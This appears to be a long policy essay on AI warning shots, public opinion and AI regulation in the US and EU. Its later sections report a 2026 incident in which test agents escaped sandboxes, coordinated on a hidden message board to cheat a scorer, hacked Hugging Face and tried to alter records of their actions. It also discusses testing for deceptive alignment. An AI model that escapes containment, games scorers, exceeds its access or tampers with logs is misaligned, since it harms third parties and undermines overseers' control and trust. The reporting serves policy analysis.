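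Kingdon's theory is better at explaining the past than at predicting. In hindsight, almost any success can look like a meeting of three streams, and the theory doesn't specify how strong each stream must be.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem onto the political agenda, such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the result depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use the event. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists pressed Congress for safer buildings. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and the discussion was mostly about relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of many years, and Congress passed a new oil pollution law the following year.

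Nuclear accidents show that the scale of a disaster can have little bearing on the response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but it transformed American regulation and led the industry to set up its own inspection body, though it produced no treaty. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in April 1986, and within five months countries had adopted two binding conventions, on reporting accidents and on helping each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft the texts, and both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl in 2011 but led only to a non-binding action plan.

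The conventions agreed soon after Chernobyl required countries to report an accident that might affect their neighbours, which addressed the Soviet Union's attempt to hide the disaster. The speed of that agreement is less impressive given that the conventions didn't require anyone to build a safer reactor.

### Does policy follow public opinion?

A focusing event can also affect policy through voters, but political scientists disagree about how much voters' opinions matter. Paul Burstein's review of the research, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), found that opinion had some effect on policy in about three quarters of the cases tested, and a stronger effect on issues that people cared about. The average effect across everything a government does is probably smaller, because researchers tend to study the prominent issues that pollsters ask about.

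Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared poll results on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with what the US government did in the four years after each poll. Once they accounted for the views of the richest tenth and of interest groups, the preferences of people with average incomes had almost no effect on policy.

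Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle class on 47 percent. So average citizens may often get what they want because wealthier people want it too. Whether that counts as influence matters more for judging democracy than for forecasting.

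Another of Gilens and Page's results is more useful for forecasting. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. So a poll showing that most people want strict AI laws is weak evidence that they will get them within a few years, though it is stronger if people also care enough to vote on the issue.

### What Covid-19 implies for AI

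Many people who work on AI policy hope for a warning shot that would prompt action on AI, as the ozone hole did on ozone depletion. But the term becomes circular if people count an event as a warning shot only when it changes minds. Warning shots then always work, because the events that changed no minds are left out.

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, used Covid-19 as a test. In early 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research was an easy case because governments often fund the work, few researchers have an interest in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI has huge commercial forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments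 could not manage the easy case, they would not manage the hard one. By October 2022 he thought the pandemic policy effort had achieved approximately nothing.

Soares's argument assumes that governments are more likely to succeed at easy tasks than at hard ones. Daniel Kokotajlo questioned this on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that governments are so large and varied that they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that Covid-19 is a single example. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10 percent hope of a sane response to AI. Other readers cited the ban on CFCs and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as successes. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them".

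Sandberg's rule explains the CFC ban, since other chemicals could do the same jobs. It also suggests that AI would be hard to ban, because a great many people want it. But the rule doesn't fit Soares's example of gain-of-function research, which hardly anyone wants and governments still haven't banned. Low demand may make a ban possible without giving anybody a strong reason to push for one.

Others doubted that the test was fair. A reader asked which campaigns had made up the "valiant effort" that Soares described. Another replied that the Biden administration had proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but that the money was later cut from the bill. That reader thought supporters had enough connections to get the proposal onto the agenda, but not enough power to protect it. A British reader reported finding it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Someone with policy experience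 said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law, and that a successful campaign on American drug prices took eight years and $100 million, whereas Soares gave his test less than two years. The later American shift on funding gain-of-function research suggests that he judged too early, although it has produced no international ban.

A defender of Soares replied that the comparison with past successes misses his point because AI is harder than anything governments have handled before. On this view, relying on governments requires evidence that somebody can make one perform better than any government ever has, and their response to Covid-19, which was worse than their response to the Y2K computer bug, provides no such evidence. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard the AI problem is, which historical cases cannot settle.

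### Could a warning shot change the companies instead?

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, said that they had never mainly been hoping for laws. They expected a warning shot to change the behaviour of AI companies, which already knew about the risk. Two other readers put numbers on the chance that a warning shot would help:

| Step | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
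| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond well | 80% | 50% have a good plan, and 35% of those get it carried out |
| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All steps together | under 5.6% | about 0.7% |

Both totals are small, but for different reasons. Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely but, if one came, gave it a 56 percent chance (0.8 × 0.7) of prompting a sufficient response. Lifland thought one was likely but gave it a less than 1 percent chance (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05) of turning disaster into success. Lifland counted only cases that would otherwise have ended in disaster, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and both men said they had made their estimates quickly. Still, the gap shows how little agreement there was even among people who shared the same worries.

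### When a warning shot would succeed

Soares and Yudkowsky have since given another reason for doubt. They argue that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a smaller disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Even so, *If Anyone Builds It* allows that a minor disaster could lead to a ban if people in government already wanted one. It cites an uncomfortable precedent, in which officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to justify doing so, though Iraq had little to do with them.

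In 2026 researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development set out a more systematic list of conditions. A useful warning shot must be likely, and it must come while there is still time to react. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. The ozone and Covid-19 alarms differ greatly on the last three conditions.

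| Condition | Ozone hole | Covid-19, as a warning about the next pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| In time | Yes | Yes, unless the next one comes soon |
| Shocking | Images of the hole, fear of skin cancer | Millions of deaths |
| Sudden | The news was, though the loss took years | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes, even to specialists | To most people, but not to specialists |
| Clear cause | Yes, from 1988 | Origin still in dispute |
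| Turned people against the source | Yes | Anger went in many directions, including at lockdowns and vaccines |
| Response ready | Treaty framework in place, substitutes in development | Many proposals, little agreement |

Covid-19 was a far greater shock than ozone depletion, so a lack of shock can't explain why the response to it fell short. This weakens the case for expecting a sufficiently terrible AI disaster to make an outside authority step in.

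The researchers doubted that the most commonly discussed AI disasters would meet all their conditions. Investigators might never find out that AI had helped to create a virus. Cyberattacks on power or water supplies could grow worse gradually and become familiar, and the obvious response would be to use more AI for defence. A military that saw AI win battles would want more of it. The conditions are plausible but untested judgements, and some successes don't satisfy them. The aerosol bans of the 1970s, for example, followed a scientific paper, without any shocking event.

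*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that most of the work happens before the event. Its author describes seeing a computer talk and knowing at once, after years of thinking through what such a moment would mean, that AI beyond human level would arrive within a lifetime. People without that preparation saw the same thing and didn't reach that conclusion. Birkland's earthquake engineers had a similar advantage over people who paid attention to building safety only after a disaster.

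### Leaders whose own lives are at stake

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that the usual historical comparisons are misleading. In most earlier cases, politicians could risk waiting for a disaster because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and nobody can count on a smaller one happening first. He thinks leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He cites nuclear weapons as evidence, since governments recognised their power before anyone had set one off.

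On this theory, leaders haven't acted because they haven't paid attention or have misunderstood the danger, and both are easier to fix than indifference. Krueger has seen concern grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks public statements and less harmful events, such as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, could be enough, and that job losses could also create the political will to stop AI.

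Covid-19 is a partial test, because it did threaten leaders personally. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, spent three nights in intensive care in April 2020, and Donald Trump went to hospital that October. Neither illness led to a lasting effort to prevent the next pandemic. But both men recovered, and the disease killed only a small share of the people it infected, so this is weak evidence about how leaders would react to something they expected to kill them and their families.

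The theory's main difficulty is that leaders may not believe AI could kill everyone. Human extinction has no precedent, and public disagreement among experts gives leaders grounds for choosing the more comfortable view. Even belief may not be enough. A leader might accept the risk for the sake of longer lives or military power, or might favour a halt but expect a rival country to cheat.

One reader who disagreed with Krueger argued that most people change their minds when something affects them emotionally, and seldom because of an abstract prediction. The reader thought the experience need not be a real disaster, and suggested realistic scenarios, films and even a video game. These can't replace evidence, but people can make them before a disaster happens and without anyone dying.

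## The alarm of 2023 and what governments had done about it since

The alarm about AI in 2023 began without a disaster. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later. GPT-4, a much more capable model, came out in March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one.

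A shorter appeal followed at the end of May. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the worst risks, and that they hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Yudkowsky had thought that only a fire alarm could create such common knowledge. The statement partly achieved this by making the concern respectable, but it didn't propose what to do next.

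Two weeks before the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Gary Marcus, who thinks talk of extinction is fantasy, testified beside him and also wanted a regulator.

### The first response

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, which was a level 2 response. On 30 October President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to notify the government and hand over the results of safety tests. No known model had yet reached that threshold. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which carries penalties for withholding information, so this was a binding rule at level 3. The order required developers only to report what they found, not to make a model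 safer.

Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration placed no duties on anyone. Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to do the testing. The institutes had scientists and computers, but they could not block a release.

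### Barnett's inference

Matthew Barnett took these events as evidence of how society would treat AI in the future. He wrote in November 2023 that many stories about AI catastrophe rest on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which governments and the public miss the danger or do little about it unless the AI safety community intervenes. He connected this assumption to Yudkowsky's picture, from a 2011 debate, of a small team building a powerful AI in a basement. Nobody would regulate a technology that had no visible effects until it took over. But by 2023 AI was reaching the public as a series of products, each a little better than the last.

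AI had so far done little harm and had tiny economic effects, yet it had already led to two famous open letters, congressional hearings, an executive order and an international summit. Barnett thought the timing showed that progress in language models, rather than campaigning, had prompted most of this. He reasoned that if people reacted so strongly to a fairly harmless technology, they would react more strongly as it became more capable and the fear of losing control spread. He therefore expected regulation to come by default and to grow stricter and broader. He also expected AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate its failures while there was still time to study them.

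Barnett concluded that campaigners should worry more about the quality of rules than about whether they would come. His example of a bad rule was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The act made it illegal to break a digital lock even when copying the material behind it was lawful, and some people think it discouraged research on cryptography. He preferred cautious, expert-guided policymaking to broad public campaigns. He still wanted people to act, but to concentrate on problems that governments would probably neglect, such as a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

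He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A tester might put the model in a realistic simulation, check its answers with a separate "lie detector" model, or question it after altering its internal numbers to make it "drunk". The tester might also create many slightly different copies of the model in the hope that an honest one would expose the others.

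Barnett had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still didn't expect to see. Habryka named any system of tests that would hold up against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it has worked out that this will get it through training and testing. His objection was that governments will regulate AI but miss the hard part of the problem. Barnett replied that if deception proved hard to catch, evidence of this would accumulate and regulators would adapt. He also asked how good the tests had to be, since catching the most dangerous deception most of the time might be enough. His reply is weakest for models that deceive their testers successfully, because the testers would then have no evidence of the deception.

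### What lasted in Washington

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it, and Congress had passed nothing that would survive a change of president.

Britain and the United States kept their safety institutes but renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the new names as part of a wider shift among governments from talking about safety to talking about investment and adoption. The later summits in Paris and India also dropped the word "safety" from their titles.

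The testing continued, though with more emphasis on national security. The American centre already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It now has agreements with more developers than it did under Biden, but the agreements are still voluntary.

Barnett's mechanism operated for a while inside the Trump administration. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered, for the first time under Trump, having the government review the most capable models before release. A senior Trump adviser spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order Trump issued in June left participation voluntary.

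### California and New York

The American rules that are still binding come from the states. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of the largest models to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. It also covered companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had asked for licensing the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Kiowa County Press quotes him complaining that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous".

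Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which drew on their report. The state senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 before it was heard by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, according to an analysis for that hearing (*SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

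Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises catastrophic risk under the law as an incident that injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill "codifies" commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so it turned level 2 promises into level 3 duties without adding much to them.

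New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments became law in March 2026 and brought the act closely into line with California's, according to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance. Under New York's act, though, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The act also creates an enforcement office funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

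New York and California both considered requiring developers to hire outside experts to check their models, and both dropped the idea. New York's original bill included the requirement, which met fierce opposition. California legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which passed in 2026 and is the first American law to require independent safety audits. A bill pending in Michigan would also require audits, while one in Massachusetts would require only disclosure, as California does.

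### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, by putting a ten-year moratorium in a large budget bill. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November.

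Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge those laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and a president can't repeal a state's laws.

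A lawsuit can have an effect before a judge rules on it. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law, mostly about discrimination, not catastrophe. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. California, New York and Illinois have kept their AI laws.

Congress may still settle the question. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It would also give the federal government an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million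 a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

In November, with Democrats due to take over the House in January 2027, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The bill has not passed either chamber. If it passed in that form, it would be the closest thing yet to what Barnett predicted.

### The European Union

The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the text in 2023. These rules have applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce the risks they pose, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice shows companies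 how to comply. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign it and Meta refused, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

Only part of the AI Act has been delayed. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin. It postponed those rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The only delay for those duties was in the original act, under which the European Commission could not investigate or fine providers for the first year.

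That year ended on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. By September the EU was somewhat better informed. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about an earlier case, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website* (2026).

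OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether they run models in environments the models can't escape from. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

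The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the act covers a model once it is on sale but not while its developer is testing it. The Commission is also short of staff. A report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The new enforcement team had 38, according to McNeil (2026).

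### The sponsors turn to the companies

On 3 September 2026 the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws addressed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to the AI companies (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The legislators called the recent hacking by AI agents a warning shot and urged the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The framework would slow the development of more capable models until work on safety had overtaken it, and outside parties would verify that everyone complied.

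The five sponsors said that this was no replacement for government action. But they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments were moving. Altman had asked the Senate for regulation in 2023. Three years later, these legislators, who had passed some, were asking companies like his to restrain themselves. They had taken their states to level 3, but they now wanted a level 2 agreement because they thought the companies could reach one sooner.

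### How the inference stands

| Measure | Level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 3, for reporting only | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration | 1 | Never binding |
| British and American institutes | 2 | Renamed, still testing models by agreement |
| California SB 1047 | Would have been 3 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 3 | In force since January 2026 |
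| New York RAISE Act | 3 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Would be 3 | Before Congress, under revision |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 3 | In force, formal investigations in preparation |

Attention and voluntary commitments came quickly, much as one would expect from Barnett's account. The European rules are his best example of binding regulation by default, since the EU was already writing a law and extended it when the technology changed. Even there the outcome was uncertain for a time, because in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation.

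The American record fits Barnett's forecast less well. He expected regulation to increase as AI became more capable, but between 2023 and early 2026 AI became far more capable while federal regulation of it shrank. One election caused the reversal, and Barnett could fairly answer that he was forecasting a trend over a decade or more. The concern about Mythos also suggests that a government hostile to regulation can still become alarmed. But if regulation comes "by default", it shouldn't depend much on who wins an election.

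The state laws took organised pressure. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and RAISE passed against what its sponsors called "ferocious opposition" from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. Some of Barnett's original evidence was also organised. The letters he counted among the signs of a spontaneous response were written by the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had been worried about AI since before ChatGPT. Spontaneous reaction and organised pressure can both be part of the explanation. ChatGPT created the audience, and people who had prepared for such a moment used it, as Kingdon's theory would predict. If those people had assumed that regulation was coming anyway, there might have been less of it.

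His advice to work on the quality of rules has held up better than his forecast, though quality and quantity proved hard to separate. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 passed the state senate with no votes against, which suggests that legislators were happy to regulate AI as long as the rules required little. Companies fought hardest against the parts that would have most changed how developers work, such as the shutdown requirement and compulsory outside testing, so anyone who wants those parts has to campaign for them.

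The forecast about deception could still come true by its 2035 deadline. SB 53 already requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires anyone to run the tests that Barnett described, so a developer that doesn't look for deception may have nothing to report. The Illinois audits could eventually require such tests. A law can't settle Habryka's question of whether the tests would catch a model that was trying to pass them.

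## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the US government's response

The hacking that the state legislators called a warning shot began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The test used a set of practice problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which can take actions such as running programs, and gave each agent its own sealed-off environment. The agents got out of these environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

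OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to find out the most that the models could do. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI later added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

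### What the agents were after

OpenAI asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. The groups took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July one agent concluded that it could not solve its problem legitimately and set up a message board inside one of OpenAI's systems. Within a few hours more than 50 others were posting there. About 1,200 agents used the board that week to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent 70,000 messages in all, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

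METR and Redwood found that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had initially thought the models broke in to get the answers to the test. But within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce an acceptable answer to any problem without solving it. They wanted to trick the scorer because they expected it to fail any agent that had obviously cheated. They were wrong about the scorer, so much of the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

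About 93 percent of the discussion on the board concerned the hardest 22 percent of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI had given the agents far more computing time than its customers get. It concluded that models behave worst when they have a task they may be unable to do and plenty of time to keep trying.

METR and Redwood looked for attempts to deceive people and found few. In one of the worst, an agent wrote a malicious change to some software and described it misleadingly. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, though the investigators did not see them change the originals. These findings are only partly reassuring, because an agent that tampers with records to fool a scorer is practising what it would need to escape human oversight.

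The investigation covered only the week from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

### Hugging Face noticed first

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
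| 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion earlier in the week, announces it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI therefore took 12 days from the start of the main attack, and a week from its peak, to learn what its agents had done. In July it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days earlier. OpenAI admitted in its August report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

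Its own employees had also raised concerns about security months before the attack, while executives were pressing for faster testing, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

No government detected the attack. If the victim had been less alert, regulators might have heard about it much later or not at all. Laws that require developers to report incidents, like those in California and New York, can't fully solve this problem, because a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed.

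OpenAI was one of four leading American developers that failed to keep a model inside a test. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

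### Different lessons from the same attack

One of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Kapoor and Narayanan instead took the same events as support for their view that danger grows gradually.

The two companies involved also drew lessons that suited their businesses. Hugging Face is built around sharing models openly, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI, which sells models with advanced hacking skills, promised better containment and monitoring but argued that defenders need access to such models. Neither company suggested that anyone should stop building them.

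OpenAI deactivated the prototype that had led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. It also put strict controls on its research systems and said these controls would slow its work. Hubinger and Shah had hoped that a warning shot would change companies in this way. An authority would have needed level 4 powers to impose the same measures, but OpenAI adopted them voluntarily and can relax them at any time.

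### What the public already wanted

Polls show that most Americans favoured regulating AI before the incident. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, over developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults that June, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent said it made them more excited than concerned.

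Neither question was about catastrophe. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 came closer, with questions about superhuman AI. In that survey, 64 percent thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. Only 5 percent wanted it as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for that kind of restriction and chose the wording, so its figure deserves more caution than Gallup's.

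By late September 2026 the public was growing more sceptical of AI, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But the incident can't have created the demand for regulation, because four fifths of the public had already expressed it a year earlier. It could only have made the demand more urgent, which is harder to measure in a poll. Gilens and Page found that even very popular changes often fail to become policy, and Congress had not passed the rules the public had wanted for some time.

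### The review that was already planned

The first federal measure after the incident stemmed from Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, five weeks before the attack. The order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most powerful models. It asked developers to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, would use classified tests to decide which models qualified.

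Some of this work began even earlier, in May, with the Commerce Department's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, described in giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The worry behind the June order was largely about Anthropic's Mythos model.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the details of the review, and officials met it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August they presented the details to the leading companies at the White House. The government would have held a similar meeting even without the attack, though the timing, two weeks after OpenAI's confession, could easily make it look like a response.

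The White House then kept the framework secret. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that only the companies that might take part would see it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A company that had not been invited would have to decide whether to join a process it had never seen. In a letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition of AI policy groups asked Trump on 9 September to make the framework public.

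The tests themselves could help someone build a cyberweapon, which is a good reason to classify them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Secrecy also makes the review hard to judge, because outsiders might never learn that the government found a dangerous flaw and a company fixed it before release, or that a company declined to take part.

Even a well-run review of this kind would probably have missed the July attack, because it covers models that a company is about to share with others. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since been released, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The danger arose during OpenAI's own testing, before any outside reviewer would normally have seen the model.

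### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Congress was more worried, and the next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Besides the FRONTIER Act, members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

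But the midterm elections were less than two months away. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the elections was "essentially shut". Everett and Gold (2026) later reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks between the two parties had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

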